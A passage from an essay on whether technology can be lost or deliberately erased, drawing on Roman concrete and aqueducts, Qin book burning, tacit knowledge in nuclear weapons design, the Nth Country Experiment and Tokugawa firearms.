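Recovery came in stages. The Roots of Progress, a blog on the history of technology, recounts that scholars found a complete copy of *On Architecture*, by the Roman architect Vitruvius, in a Swiss monastery in 1414. In the early 1500s a builder named Fra Giovanni Giocondo followed it and used pozzolana for a bridge in Paris. In 1756 the English engineer John Smeaton, who had to rebuild the Eddystone lighthouse, developed a mortar that could withstand the sea. *Palaeoportology* (2024), a study of ancient harbours, likewise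 finds little progress in large maritime structures until the eighteenth century. Large-scale marine concrete was therefore missing for about 1,550 years, longer than is usually claimed. Hydraulic mortar itself, however, never disappeared from the former Roman world.

### The recipe and the standing walls

Roman concrete contains small white lumps of lime. In *Hot mixing*, Seymour, Maragh and colleagues (2023) proposed that the mixing method produced these lumps, which researchers used to attribute to careless mixing or badly burned limestone. They sampled the city wall of Privernum, near Rome, and mapped the chemical elements in broken and polished pieces. From the composition of the lumps, they concluded that the builders had added quicklime directly to the mix, either instead of slaked lime or along with it. The method is called hot mixing because quicklime gives off heat when it meets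 water.

The lime lumps may help explain why the walls have lasted. When a crack lets in water, lime from a lump can dissolve, travel into the crack and crystallise there. To test this, Seymour and colleagues added quicklime to a modern mix of cement, fly ash and sand, cracked the samples, and found that cracks up to half a millimetre wide healed. The test shows that the mechanism works in a modern mix, but not that Roman builders knew about it.

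The proposal contradicted Vitruvius, who wrote in the first century BC that builders slaked the lime before adding anything else. Better evidence came from Pompeii, where the eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 buried a house during building work. MIT News' *Pompeii offers insights into ancient Roman building technology* reports that the same research group, led by Admir Masic, found piles of dry material ready for use, with intact pieces of quicklime already mixed into the volcanic ash. The group also used isotope measurements to distinguish hot-mixed from slaked lime in the walls.

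Masic has suggested two explanations for why Vitruvius's account differs from the evidence at Pompeii. Readers may have misunderstood Vitruvius, who does mention heat during mixing. In Cyprus Mail's *Scientists discover secrets of ancient Roman concrete at Pompeii* (2025), Masic also suggested that Vitruvius's method may have been out of date by AD 79, comparing a century of Roman building to the change from rotary telephones to smartphones. That comparison is surely too strong, but building practice could have changed after Vitruvius wrote. Live Science's *This has re-written our understanding of Roman concrete manufacture* adds that it is hard to tell how widely builders used the Pompeii method.

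The question is still open. Zhu, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Mineralized carbonates contribute to the millennial durability of Roman concrete*, studied a piece of concrete from a second-century latrine at Hadrian's Villa. They found similar lumps but no direct evidence of deliberate hot mixing, and thought incomplete burning and partial slaking were a more conservative explanation for the textures. They attribute much of the concrete's strength to calcite, which formed as leftover lime slowly absorbed carbon dioxide. All the lime in their sample has turned to calcite, so they could not tell whether a particle had started as quicklime or slaked lime. A heap of unused quicklime and ash at Pompeii is more direct evidence of the method used there than any hardened wall, but it does not establish how Hadrian's builders mixed concrete fifty years later.

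Renaissance builders therefore had the leading Roman textbook and hundreds of standing examples, but could not have learned from them for certain when to add the water, which an apprentice on the site at Pompeii would have known by the end of his first day. This is an example of tacit knowledge, and of how chemical change in a finished product can destroy the evidence of how people made it.

However, the loss mattered less than it might seem, because people who can't copy a technology exactly may still find another way to the same result. Artioli and colleagues describe how Smeaton tried several limestones and found that those containing clay worked better than the pure white stone Vitruvius recommended. For the lighthouse, he mixed equal parts of clay-rich limestone and Italian pozzolan. He did not recover the Roman recipe, but he didn't need it, because he knew what the mortar had to do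 and could test his own mixtures.

### Water, domes and gears

By the third century, eleven aqueducts supplied the city of Rome, some from springs dozens of kilometres away. The Goths cut them in 537 while besieging the city. Popes repaired several in the eighth century, and the Aqua Virgo, which runs mostly underground, kept delivering some water through the Middle Ages. But Rome did not get a major new aqueduct until 1587, about 1,050 years after the siege. This is one of the few cases that closely match the usual claim that Roman technology was lost for a thousand years.

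The Avars, a people from the steppe, cut Constantinople's main aqueduct in 626. The city managed with less water for the next 140 years, during which its population shrank. In 766 the emperor Constantine V restored the aqueduct, using thousands of workmen he had to bring in from the provinces. The empire could still find the labour and skill when an emperor decided to pay for them. In the West, monks had the money and patience for smaller schemes. By the 1160s the cathedral priory at Canterbury had piped spring water, settling tanks and flushed drains.

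Roman cities also had public latrines, baths and sewers, and no western city built a complete sewer system on a larger scale until the nineteenth century. The benefit to health is less clear. Piers Mitchell, who studies ancient parasites, reviewed the evidence in 2016 and found that whipworm and roundworm did not become rarer under Roman rule. Dirty water in the communal baths and the use of human waste as fertiliser may explain this. The loss of the sewers was a loss of engineering, and perhaps of comfort, but it did not necessarily make people sicker.

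The Pantheon in Rome, completed in AD 128, has a concrete dome 142 feet (43 metres) across. The University of Washington's *The History of Concrete* (2018) describes how the builders varied the stone in the mix, from heavy basalt in the foundations to light pumice near the top, without understanding the chemistry of the lime. No dome in Europe was as wide until Filippo Brunelleschi finished the one on Florence cathedral in 1436, about 1,300 years later.

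The gap between the Pantheon's dome and Brunelleschi's is the most quoted of all, but it is misleading as a measure of builders' ordinary skill. The Romans themselves never matched the Pantheon in the three and a half centuries before the western empire ended. Hagia Sophia's dome, at about 31 metres, is more than a quarter narrower. Part of it fell in 558, and Justinian's engineers replaced it with a steeper one, most of which still stands. Persian builders finished a brick dome about 25 metres wide at Soltaniyeh in 1312. Brunelleschi also built in brick, but he laid it so that each ring held itself up during construction, a different method from the one the Romans used for the Pantheon. People went on building large domes throughout the period, though none as wide as the Pantheon's.

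Geared instruments are harder to trace. In 1901 divers recovered a corroded bronze mechanism with thirty surviving gears from a ship that had sunk near the Greek island of Antikythera in the first century BC. Its user turned a handle, and the dials showed the positions of the sun and moon, the moon's phases and the dates of possible eclipses. Nothing as complex survives from the next fourteen centuries. In 1364 Giovanni de' Dondi of Padua completed an astronomical clock with over a hundred wheels. It showed the movements of the sun, the moon and the five planets then known.

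Simpler gearing survived in between. A Byzantine portable sundial from about the fifth or sixth century, now in London's Science Museum, has a small set of gears that showed the age of the moon. Around the year 1000 the Persian scholar al-Biruni described an instrument with a very similar gear train, which suggests that craftsmen handed the design down for about five hundred years, first in the eastern Mediterranean and then in the Islamic world. An astrolabe with a geared calendar also survives from Isfahan, dated 1221.

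We don't know how much of the Greeks' more advanced knowledge of gearing survived. Bronze is valuable, and people melted down old instruments, so the Antikythera mechanism exists only because it spent two thousand years on the seabed. Cicero mentions similar devices by Archimedes and Posidonius, but none survive. If that one shipwreck had not been discovered, historians would probably say that the Greeks never built such machines. Later machines could also have been melted down, leaving no evidence. Whenever the knowledge was lost, the fall of Rome is an unlikely cause, because no complex gearing has been found even from the empire's richest period.

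### Pots, tiles and ships

The ordinary things people owned are a better measure of what they lost than astronomical calculators, which most people in the Roman Empire never saw. The Oxford historian and archaeologist Bryan Ward-Perkins based *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005) on this idea. He concentrated on pottery because it breaks easily but rarely decays, nobody bothers to loot it, and its clay and style show where it came from. Archaeologists can therefore compare how well people made pots, how many they used and how far the pots travelled.

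Under the empire, even poor farms in Italy had well-made tableware from distant factories. In Rome, Monte Testaccio, a hill beside the river port, consists of broken oil jars, about 53 million by the estimate Ward-Perkins uses. After the empire's end in the West, people made do with fewer and rougher pots, most of them local. In Britain, potters stopped using the wheel early in the fifth century and did not use it again for almost three hundred years. In Roman Italy, even barns and cottages had tiled roofs, and Ward-Perkins thinks tiles did not become as common there again until the fourteenth or fifteenth century. By these measures, Britain fell below its level before the Roman conquest.

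That last finding needs explaining, because Iron Age Britons had made decent pots without belonging to an empire. Ward-Perkins argues that Roman Britons had come to rely on specialists and distant suppliers, so when trade failed, few people nearby knew how to make what they needed. This is the loss of organisation described earlier. It suggests that an advanced economy can fall further than a simple one because its people have given up the simpler skills.

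The timing of the decline varied by region. It reached Britain soon after 400, much of Italy in the sixth century and the Aegean around 600. In Syria and Palestine, good pottery and busy towns continued under Arab rule into the eighth century.

The main weakness of Ward-Perkins's method is that pots and tiles are better evidence of production and trade than of welfare. Wooden bowls and thatched roofs rot, so archaeologists undercount them. In 2008, Monica Giannecchini and Jacopo Moggi-Cecchi measured skeletons from central Italy and found that people there were shorter in Roman times than either before or afterwards. Medieval peasants may have eaten better despite having cruder pots, perhaps because fewer people shared the land and there was no imperial tax collector. The evidence of lost industry still stands, but it is harder to say whether living standards fell.

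Pots and oil travelled mostly by sea, and Western Europe took a long time to equal the scale of Roman shipping. A merchant ship that sank off southern France in the first century BC could carry around 400 tons, and the grain ships that fed Rome were probably larger. In the East, grain fleets sailed from Egypt to Constantinople until the Persians conquered Egypt around 618. Italian merchants had ships of comparable size in the later Middle Ages, and by the fifteenth century the largest Genoese ships carried about 1,000 tons.

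Historians measure the volume of trade by counting shipwrecks. A. J. Parker's 1992 catalogue lists more than a thousand ancient and medieval wrecks in the Mediterranean and the Roman provinces, most of them from around the first centuries BC and AD. Carrier uses a chart of wrecks by date, on which the number falls by about half by AD 250 and to roughly a sixteenth of the Roman level by the end of the early Middle Ages. He reasons that about the same percentage of ships sinks in every period, so fewer wrecks must mean fewer voyages.

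Shipwreck counts depend on what divers notice and where they search. Divers usually notice a mound of amphorae, the clay jars used to ship wine and oil. From about the second century AD, merchants in the West began to use wooden barrels instead, which rot away with the ship. Divers have also searched the coasts of France and Italy much more thoroughly than those of North Africa. Trade certainly shrank, since the pottery on land shows it too, but a figure like one sixteenth is not a reliable measure of how much.

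### How far output fell, and when

Greenland's ice provides a check that does not depend on what divers find. Roman workers smelted lead ore to extract silver, and the wind carried some of the lead dust to the Arctic, where snow buried it. For *Lead pollution recorded in Greenland ice indicates European emissions tracked plagues, wars* (2018), McConnell, Wilson and colleagues gradually melted 423 metres of ice core and measured the lead in the water as it ran off. They obtained about twelve readings for each year of the Roman period, whereas earlier historians had relied on 18 samples for the whole period from 1100 BC to AD 800.

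McConnell and colleagues dated the ice by counting its annual layers, with an error of one or two years. They subtracted the lead that would have come from dust and volcanoes, then used a model of the atmosphere to estimate how much lead Europe had emitted. The estimate could be wrong by a factor of two overall. They also assumed that ancient winds blew much as they did in the twentieth century. Smelting in northern Spain or Germany sent two to five times as much lead to the site as the same amount of smelting in southern Spain, so a shift in mining between these regions could look like a rise or fall in total output.

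Emissions in the empire's first two centuries were nearly four times as high as in the last decades of the Republic. They dropped sharply from 165, when the Antonine plague, probably smallpox, broke out, and were lowest during the wars and epidemics of the third century. The first major recovery came only around 750, with new mining in France and England. The slump lasted nearly six centuries and began three centuries before the western empire fell, while the imperial government, its roads and its engineers were still in place. If the dates are right, the usual account, in which the decline followed the fall, is wrong for this industry at least.

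Lead smelting also depended on demand for silver. The government reduced the silver in its main coin to under 4 per cent, and from the late third century it relied mainly on gold and copper coins. With less use for silver, there was less reason to smelt lead, whether or not people still knew how. The ice is therefore good evidence about mining and money, but weaker evidence about technology in general.

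The population of the city of Rome fell even more steeply. Augustus recorded handouts of money or grain to between 200,000 and 320,000 male citizens. Adding women, children, slaves and foreigners, historians usually estimate a total of around a million. No such records exist for the years after the sixth-century wars, so historians estimate from the area still inhabited that a few tens of thousands remained. Rome did not have a million inhabitants again until the 1930s, so by that measure the loss lasted well over 1,400 years. But the city's population is a poor measure of Italy's technology. Ancient Rome was so large because it could take grain from Egypt and North Africa as tax, and it shrank when it lost those provinces.

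Carrier also uses the share of people living in cities, which in Italy fell from about 20 per cent to below 10. He infers from this and the fall in population that tens of millions starved. The figures cannot show that, because plague killed many people, others moved to the countryside, and a population can halve over several centuries without a famine if slightly fewer children survive in each generation.

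### Survival in the East and invention in the West

While the western provinces grew poorer, scholars elsewhere kept much of the theory. Copyists in Constantinople preserved Greek works on mathematics, medicine and machines. From the eighth century, translators in Baghdad put many of them into Arabic, and the *Mechanics* of the Greek engineer Hero of Alexandria survives complete only in that translation. Engineers in the Islamic world also added to what they inherited. In ninth-century Baghdad, three brothers known as the Banu Musa described about a hundred devices, and in 1206 al-Jazari described elaborate water clocks and pumps. In 1175 Gerard of Cremona, working in Toledo, finished translating Ptolemy's *Almagest*, a treatise on astronomy, from Arabic into Latin. Monks in the West had also kept copying Vitruvius's treatise on architecture, though few builders read it.

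Western Europeans also developed new technology during the period when they had supposedly lost it. Some of it extended Roman practice. The Romans built watermills on a large scale, and Carrier describes a second-century complex at Barbegal in southern France that had sixteen wheels and could grind 25 tons of flour a day. No early medieval lord had anything like it. But the Domesday survey of 1086 lists around 6,000 mills in England alone, which means that small mills had spread to a large share of its villages. This is consistent with Kaczynski's distinction, since a machine that a village could maintain became more common after the empire ended.

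The heavy plough, which turns over wet clay soils instead of scratching them, is a more disputed case. James Hannam, whom Carrier attacks, credits it with helping to raise harvests in the early Middle Ages, and Carrier answers that the Romans already had it. Both can be right, because the plough made the most difference in northern Europe, where it came into general use long after the Romans had left. In a 2016 paper, Thomas Andersen, Peter Jensen and Christian Skovsgaard compared regions with and without clay soil, and attributed more than a tenth of the growth in Europe's population density and towns during the high Middle Ages to the plough.

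Other devices were new to Europe. Windmills with sails that turn in a vertical plane appeared around the North Sea in the 1180s, though Persian millers had used a different kind, with upright axles, by the tenth century. Italian craftsmen made the first spectacles in about 1286. Around the same time, somebody in Western Europe built the first mechanical clock, in which a falling weight drives the wheels and an escapement releases them one tooth at a time. The Antikythera mechanism had better gears than the early clocks, but a person had to turn its handle. So by 1300 Western Europeans could do several things that no Roman could, though they still had fewer tiled roofs and worse harbours than the Romans had.

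### How far Rome is a precedent for worldwide reversion

The Roman case supports the claim that a large society can go without useful technology for centuries. It also shows that the people who organise or pay for production have to disappear first. In nearly every case above, production stopped after they had gone, and the skill faded later because nobody practised it. A worldwide reversion would follow this pattern even more strongly, since hardly any modern machine could keep working without its suppliers for as long as the aqueducts did without their builders.

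The Roman losses were also regional. Western Europeans could learn from Constantinople, Baghdad and Toledo, much as the Polar Inuit relearned the kayak from migrants. A worldwide reversion would leave no such neighbours, so its losses might well last longer, though it is hard to say how much longer. Outsiders sped up the recovery of astronomy and mathematics, but Smeaton found his mortar by experiment and Brunelleschi had no foreign dome to copy. The Roman evidence suggests that isolation slows recovery without preventing it.

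Nobody planned the loss of technology after the fall of Rome. No ruler in the fifth century wanted people to forget concrete, none banned it afterwards, and monks could legally copy Vitruvius. Reversionists would presumably try to destroy such texts and punish people who experimented, and the fall of Rome does not show whether that would work. A ban might make the loss last longer, but it would require inspectors, courts and worldwide communication, and the western provinces lost this kind of organisation along with their aqueducts.

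The loss was partial. Farmers still ploughed, smiths still worked iron, and some people could still read. A strict reversionist wants to keep technology at roughly this level. Medieval Europeans started from there, with no plan to industrialise and far fewer people than the Roman Empire had ruled, and within about eight hundred years they had windmills, spectacles and clocks.

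## Whether knowledge can be erased on purpose

Reversionists would have to destroy knowledge on purpose, whereas the Roman losses were unplanned. They would have to erase written instructions, from school textbooks to factory drawings, and tacit knowledge, the skill that people pass on in person. They would also have to deal with the awareness that a thing can be done, which someone can have without knowing how to do it.

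### Written instructions

The most famous attempt to destroy a body of writing took place in China in 213 BC, eight years after the king of Qin conquered his last rival and became the First Emperor. According to Macmillan's world history textbook, his minister Li Si complained that scholars were using records of the past to belittle the emperor and undermine his support. The historian Sima Qian, writing about a century later, recorded the decree that followed. People had to hand over the *Odes* (ancient poems), the *Documents* (ancient speeches) and the writings of the philosophical schools for officials to burn. Anyone who still had banned books after thirty days faced branding and forced labour on the walls. The penalty for discussing the *Odes* and *Documents* with others was death, and officials who knew of an offence but didn't report it shared the guilt.

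The decree exempted books on medicine, divination and farming, and required anyone who wanted to study these subjects to learn from officials. Li Si wanted to silence political criticism, so he had no reason to burn a farming manual. Reversionists would instead have to burn the manuals and leave the poems alone. That would probably be harder to enforce, since far more people have a practical use for a book on treating fevers or repairing pumps than for a collection of old speeches.

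Even the easier task of suppressing books largely failed in Qin China. The Historian's Hut's *The Tale of How Fu Sheng and Kong Anguo Protected Historic Books* (2022) describes how Fu Sheng, a scholar at the Qin court, sealed up a small library of banned books. According to Sima Qian, he hid the *Documents* in a wall and fled during the civil war that ended the dynasty. When he returned, many chapters were gone, but he taught the remaining 29 to students. Kong Anguo, a descendant of Confucius, recovered about ten more from a copy in an older script. The Han dynasty revoked the ban in 191 BC, and *China*, a short history of the episode, reports that people then made every effort to find the old books. The ban had lasted 22 years, so people who had studied the texts before it were still alive to teach them.

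Many of those people had also escaped punishment. According to tradition, the emperor buried hundreds of scholars alive in 212 BC, but *Le Premier Empereur et les lettrés. L'exécution de 212 avant J.-C* argues that his victims were mainly magicians who had deceived him. Early Han texts do not mention such an execution of scholars, and many scholars who had lived under the Qin were still active in the first decades of the Han.

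Some writing did disappear for good. Sima Qian thought the *Odes* and *Documents* came back because many families had copies at home, whereas the historical records of the royal house of Zhou were lost because it held the only copies. The Qin government may have kept some banned books for itself. Then Again's *The Burning of the Books*, a brief chronology, mentions one copy of each Confucian work in the state library. If so, those copies were at risk when a rebel army burned the Qin palaces in 206 BC.

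Sima Qian's explanation can be put as a simple formula. Suppose that n copies of a text exist and that each has the same chance, s, of escaping destruction. If the copies escape or perish independently, the chance that at least one survives is:

1 − (1 − s)^n

If there are 100 copies of a text and officials have a 99 per cent chance of finding each one, the text still has a 63 per cent chance of surviving. If there are 100,000 copies, about a thousand would survive the same search. To have an even chance of destroying all 100,000, officials would have to reduce each copy's chance of escape to about seven in a million. These figures assume that each copy's fate is independent, whereas one fire can destroy a whole library. But scribes in Qin China wrote each copy by hand on strips of bamboo or wood, while modern publishers print popular textbooks in very large numbers and sell them in many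 countries. Officials would also have to find the hundreds of other books that contain the same physics.

The philosopher William MacAskill argues that most digital archives would not outlast a long collapse that set civilisation back by a century or more. He wants to preserve knowledge, but his argument would also help someone trying to destroy it. Solid-state drives store data as electric charge, which leaks away when the power is off, so consumer models may start losing data after a few years. Hard disks keep data longer, but after decades of disuse their moving parts often need specialist work before anyone can run them safely. Data centres also need cooling, fire protection and maintenance. However, GitHub, a company that stores software, has put copies of code in an Arctic vault, on film designed to last 500 to 1,000 years. Some newer methods store data in quartz glass or DNA, but reading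 it would require sophisticated equipment.

Even a perfectly preserved disk would be of little use by itself. To run a program from it, people would need working chips, a compatible operating system and the other software the program depends on. MacAskill expects most of the old hardware to fail, as capacitors dry out and solder joints crack. He thinks a recovering society would have to reinvent much of modern computing before it could run an old AI system.

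Some readers who replied to MacAskill were less worried about the loss. One pointed out that digital data can outlive any single device if people keep copying it, much as DNA outlives the body that carries it. Another noted that books are cheap to make and easy to read, and guessed that the most important ideas behind AI would fit in a small one, though applying them would take a lot of work. A third expected a recovering society to invest heavily in finding out what its predecessors had known, because historians would be fascinated and anyone who learned which lines of research had succeeded could make a fortune.

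The reply about copying fails in a pre-industrial world, which has no electricity and no new drives. The reply about books is much stronger. An AI model with a trillion numbers, printed at a thousand to a page, would fill two million 500-page books. Nobody would keep such a copy, so the trained model would disappear with the disks. The method for training it takes up far less space and already exists on paper. Someone trying to erase AI could therefore wait for the finished systems to decay, but would have to track down the ideas behind them.

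MacAskill expects acid-free paper and microfilm to survive for centuries in decent conditions, but after that somebody has to make new copies. People in a low-technology world would have good reasons to copy books on medicine, metalworking and arithmetic, and much less reason to copy a book on chip design. Some might copy it anyway, as medieval monks copied Vitruvius.

### Tacit knowledge

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) made the best-known case that people could lose a modern technology even if its textbooks survived. They were responding to the common claim that nuclear disarmament is pointless because nobody can uninvent the bomb. If bomb design depends on tacit knowledge, which documents alone cannot pass on, the ability to design bombs could be lost when the designers die.

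They summarised their evidence for newspaper readers in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*. The physicists of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme, at first thought that designing the weapon would be the easy part. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join the design laboratory at Los Alamos because its task was too simple. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

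Countries that tried to copy the result also had trouble. In 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of an American design. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe, and Stalin gave them top priority, but they still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. Much of that time went into building a nuclear industry in a country ruined by war, so missing skill can't account for all of the delay. Britain is a better test in one respect, because several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb. It also took longer than the Manhattan Project, and its design differed significantly from the American one.

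MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed designers at Los Alamos and at Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory. By then the laboratories had design programs of up to a million lines of code, but the designers insisted that these did not replace human judgement. The United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers, and the number was falling as people retired.

They concluded that if design stops and no new generation learns from the old one, nuclear weapons will have been uninvented "in an important (though qualified) sense". Anyone who wanted them again would have to reinvent them rather than copy them. But they did not expect the physics in textbooks to vanish, short of a social catastrophe, and their research did not rule out that people willing to take short cuts could make a crude device fairly quickly.

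*Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (Dennis, 2013), an article in a CIA journal, gives an even clearer example. When the Livermore laboratory opened in 1952, its staff had access to all the written knowledge of Los Alamos, and their first two tests still failed. Part of the reason was that they were deliberately trying unfamiliar designs, but they also had no experience. Dennis estimates that it takes about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good weapons designer. He nevertheless concludes that missing tacit knowledge probably won't stop a programme, but makes it slower and more expensive, with more failures at the start.

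After the United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992, experienced weapons designers could no longer use tests to train their successors. MacKenzie and Spinardi warned that even a test ban might cause a loss of knowledge. The sociologists Benjamin Sims and Christopher Henke later studied how the weapons laboratories worked to repair the credibility of what they knew. Such repair requires an institution with money and staff, which a pre-industrial world would not provide for any modern technology.

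Dennis also describes how skill can move from people into equipment. The polymerase chain reaction, a method for copying DNA, at first worked only in laboratories that had a technician with "golden hands". Manufacturers later built the procedure into a standard machine, so users now need only learn to operate it. This makes a technology much easier to spread while industry keeps running. After a reversion it would hinder that spread, because people who had only used the machine could not do its work by hand.

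Skills have usually spread through personal contact. Dennis recounts that Ernest Lawrence's group published many papers about the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator he invented, but physicists who wanted to build one often failed without help from one of his students. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) found that countries with successful nuclear programmes almost never recruited foreign experts for important work. They often sent their own scientists to train in laboratories abroad, which would not exist after a worldwide reversion.

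Tacit knowledge is therefore the easiest kind to erase. A regime would only have to stop people from practising or teaching a skill for one working lifetime, perhaps forty or fifty years. It would not have to kill experts, as the Khmer Rouge killed educated people in Cambodia. But people originally gained all of this skill by trial and error, and they could do so again. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, accepts that no process can guarantee permanent disarmament, because a state determined to rearm, whatever the time and cost, could probably do so. He distinguishes weak decline, where production stops but the people and equipment remain, from strong decline, where the materials and skilled people are gone as well. Recovery from strong decline is possible but very hard.

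### The Nth Country Experiment

An American experiment seems to contradict the idea that a technology can be uninvented. Officials wanted to know how easily another country, the "Nth", could build nuclear weapons. In 1964 the Livermore laboratory asked David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, to produce a credible weapon design from public sources. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966.

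According to the National Security Archive (2025), which has published the declassified papers, the physicists had to avoid all classified information and could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that facial expressions couldn't give anything away. When they wanted to test an idea, they described the test on paper, and anonymous weapons designers calculated the result and sent it back, according to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026). The project was supposed to take one year, but the team submitted its final design in 1967 after three years and about three person-years of work.

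The team learned whether the design would work only after they had finished briefing officials around the country. Dobson later recalled that James Frank, a weapons designer at Livermore, told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. The State Department also called the design workable in an announcement at the time.

Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, doubts that this is enough to call it a success. Censors have removed the technical conclusions from the published report, and the surviving fragments of an official critique suggest that the physicists were overconfident. The laboratory's calculations differed from some of theirs. Frank made his remark from memory decades later, and "the same order of magnitude" covers a wide range. The State Department announcement, which became public after Wellerstein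 wrote, shows that officials considered the design a success but doesn't explain how they reached that judgement.

The design may have been good, but Wellerstein stresses that the physicists built nothing, and much of the tacit knowledge in MacKenzie and Spinardi's account comes in during building. They could also use Livermore's computers, a large technical library, and professional designers who calculated the results of their imagined tests, all of which a pre-industrial scholar would lack. Frank did not think that just any three physicists could have done it, since these three were in the top quarter of American physics doctorates.

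The experiment is therefore strong evidence that removing only the instructions for one dangerous machine would not reliably erase the knowledge of how to build it. If governments left universities, libraries and industry in place, capable people might reconstruct the design within a few years. This is presumably why a reversionist wants to remove everything at once. The experiment is much weaker evidence about what people could do after such a removal, when there would be no trained physicists to hire.

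### Knowing that it can be done

Dobson thought his team's one big advantage over the scientists of the Manhattan Project was that "we knew it could work". General Leslie Groves, who had run that project, made the same point in 1945, in testimony quoted by Burr (2003) in *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns*. He said that the big secret was that "the thing went off", and that the world's scientists learned more from this than they could have from anything else.

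Awareness helps because it changes how people interpret failure. Suppose that an inventor gives a machine an initial probability p of being possible, and that each serious attempt would succeed with probability s if it is. After n failures, Bayes' theorem reduces the probability that the machine is possible to:

p(1 − s)^n / [p(1 − s)^n + 1 − p]

If p is one half and s is one in twenty, the probability drops to about 26 per cent after 20 failures and about 7 per cent after 50. Most inventors, and certainly most of their backers, would have given up by then. But somebody who knows that the machine once existed starts with p equal to 1, and the probability stays at 1 however many attempts fail. Each failure shows only that one attempt was wrong, so the next is still worth paying for.

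Knowing that a fission weapon is possible could save a later government the time and political effort that the United States spent on that question before and during the Manhattan Project. Dennis recounts that physicists could hardly interest the American armed services in such a weapon at first. It took three committees of the National Academy of Sciences before President Roosevelt approved a large effort, and nobody achieved a chain reaction until December 1942.

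However, people can know that something is possible without knowing how to do it. Medieval builders could see from the Pantheon that a very wide concrete dome was possible, but they did not build another. People knew from watching birds that flight was possible long before they could build aircraft. Such knowledge shortens a search only when the necessary materials and skills are almost available, so it would matter little in the first centuries after a reversion and a great deal near the end of the recovery.

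Technical knowledge would be very hard to remove. Even if every technical book disappeared, people would still live among railway cuttings, tunnels and concrete dams, and would find machine parts when they dug. They could learn more from some of these remains than from others. A steam engine is fairly easy to understand from its parts, because a smith can see that the piston fits the cylinder and that a pipe leads from the boiler. They could learn almost nothing from a chip, because its smallest components are too small to see with any light microscope and it does nothing observable without electricity. AI would leave even less to examine, since a ruined data centre contains only racks of dead chips and wires.

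People would still hear and read about AI, at least in old newspapers and novels. But a story can turn into a legend when there is no object to support it. After five hundred years, readers might take an account of machines that answered questions about as seriously as an account of dragons. In the formula, p would then have fallen from 1 to something much lower. This is speculation, but awareness of AI might fade sooner than awareness of railways.

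A ban would work against this forgetting. Inspectors must know what a steam engine is to confiscate one, and every generation would learn from a law against thinking machines that somebody once thought them possible. While their ban was still in force, Butler's Erewhonians relearned much of what they had banned. If reversionists dropped the ban to let the memory die, nothing would stop people from experimenting.

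### Steam engines, chips and AI

Steam engines would be the hardest to erase. Thomas Newcomen, an English ironmonger, built the first practical one in 1712 with craftsmen who worked in brass, iron and lead. A pre-industrial world would need most of those skills to make ploughs, pumps and cooking pots, so they could not be erased. Beyond those skills, a builder would need only the design, which fits on a page, and the knowledge that it works, which anyone could get from a rusted engine. Strict policing might suppress engines for a few generations. After that, their absence would depend on whether anyone wanted to build them and could afford to.

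Knowledge of chipmaking would be easier to erase, because it depends on specialist skills and on machines that other specialists make. Most of the people with those skills would be dead within about fifty years of the last factory closing. Paper textbooks on the physics might survive for centuries, and people would probably remember that computers had existed, but neither would be enough to let them make a chip. They would have to redevelop the skills step by step, and the time this took would depend mainly on how fast they could rebuild the industries that supply a chip factory.

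AI would disappear first, mostly without anyone trying to erase it. No trained system could run once the working computers were gone, and the files would decay within decades. Researchers' practical experience, including what they had learned about alignment, would last no longer than they did. The central ideas could survive in a single book, but nobody could use them without chips. Anyone who got rid of chips would therefore have little need to burn papers on AI. Burning the papers while chip factories kept running would achieve much less, since engineers would still have the computers, the mathematics and the knowledge that AI had worked before.

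## Attempts to hold a country at a lower level of technology

Even if reversionists erased most modern knowledge, people could start experimenting again, and somebody would have to stop them to keep technology pre-industrial. No authority has tried to do this worldwide, but rulers and occupiers have tried to hold back technology in single countries. The best-known cases are firearms in Tokugawa Japan, German industry after the Second World War, and Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge.

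### Firearms in Tokugawa Japan

Portuguese travellers brought matchlock guns, in which a burning cord lights the powder, to Japan in 1543. The country was in a long civil war, and the guns spread quickly. Japanese smiths were making copies within two years. Most of the fighting ended when the Tokugawa family came to power in 1603. Its heads ruled as shoguns, or military governors, from Edo (now Tokyo) until 1868, while lords ran their own domains under them.

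Noel Perrin, who taught English at Dartmouth College, argued in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) that the Japanese adopted firearms and then abandoned them. According to a summary in Kirkus Reviews when the book came out, Japanese makers improved the matchlock, for example with a waterproof cover that let soldiers fire in the rain, and by 1575 the gun had beaten the sword on the battlefield. After 1637 the Japanese turned away from guns for more than two hundred years, until American warships arrived. Perrin thought warriors disliked a weapon that let a peasant kill a trained swordsman, and that they could safely give it up because Japan was hard to invade.

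The story appealed to people who feared nuclear weapons because it seemed to show that a country could choose to go backwards and still prosper. Perrin wrote that it proved a no-growth economy is compatible with a prosperous and civilised life. In *A Giant Step Back*, an otherwise favourable review of the book, Watt (1979) could not see how the story proved this.

Historians of Japan have since rejected the story itself. Enomoto's article *Giving Up the Gun* (2018), which borrows Perrin's title to dispute it, collects their findings from domain records. In the main parts of the Kumamoto domain, villagers had 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers had more than 1,000 and the lord's warriors had 200. The 955 households on Shiiba mountain had 436 guns in 1745 and 586 in 1836. After a large peasant uprising in 1637–38, one lord confiscated 324 guns from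 the surviving rebels, but his successor returned them in 1639, two years after the date Perrin gives for the gun's abandonment. One estimate puts the number of guns in circulation during the whole Tokugawa period at 150,000 to 200,000.

The "sword hunt" of 1588, which the warlord Toyotomi Hideyoshi ordered before the Tokugawa came to power, was also more limited than it seems. Its first article required villagers to give up every kind of weapon, including guns. In practice, officials were mostly interested in swords, and more in who carried them than in who owned them, because they wanted people to be able to tell a warrior from a farmer at a glance.

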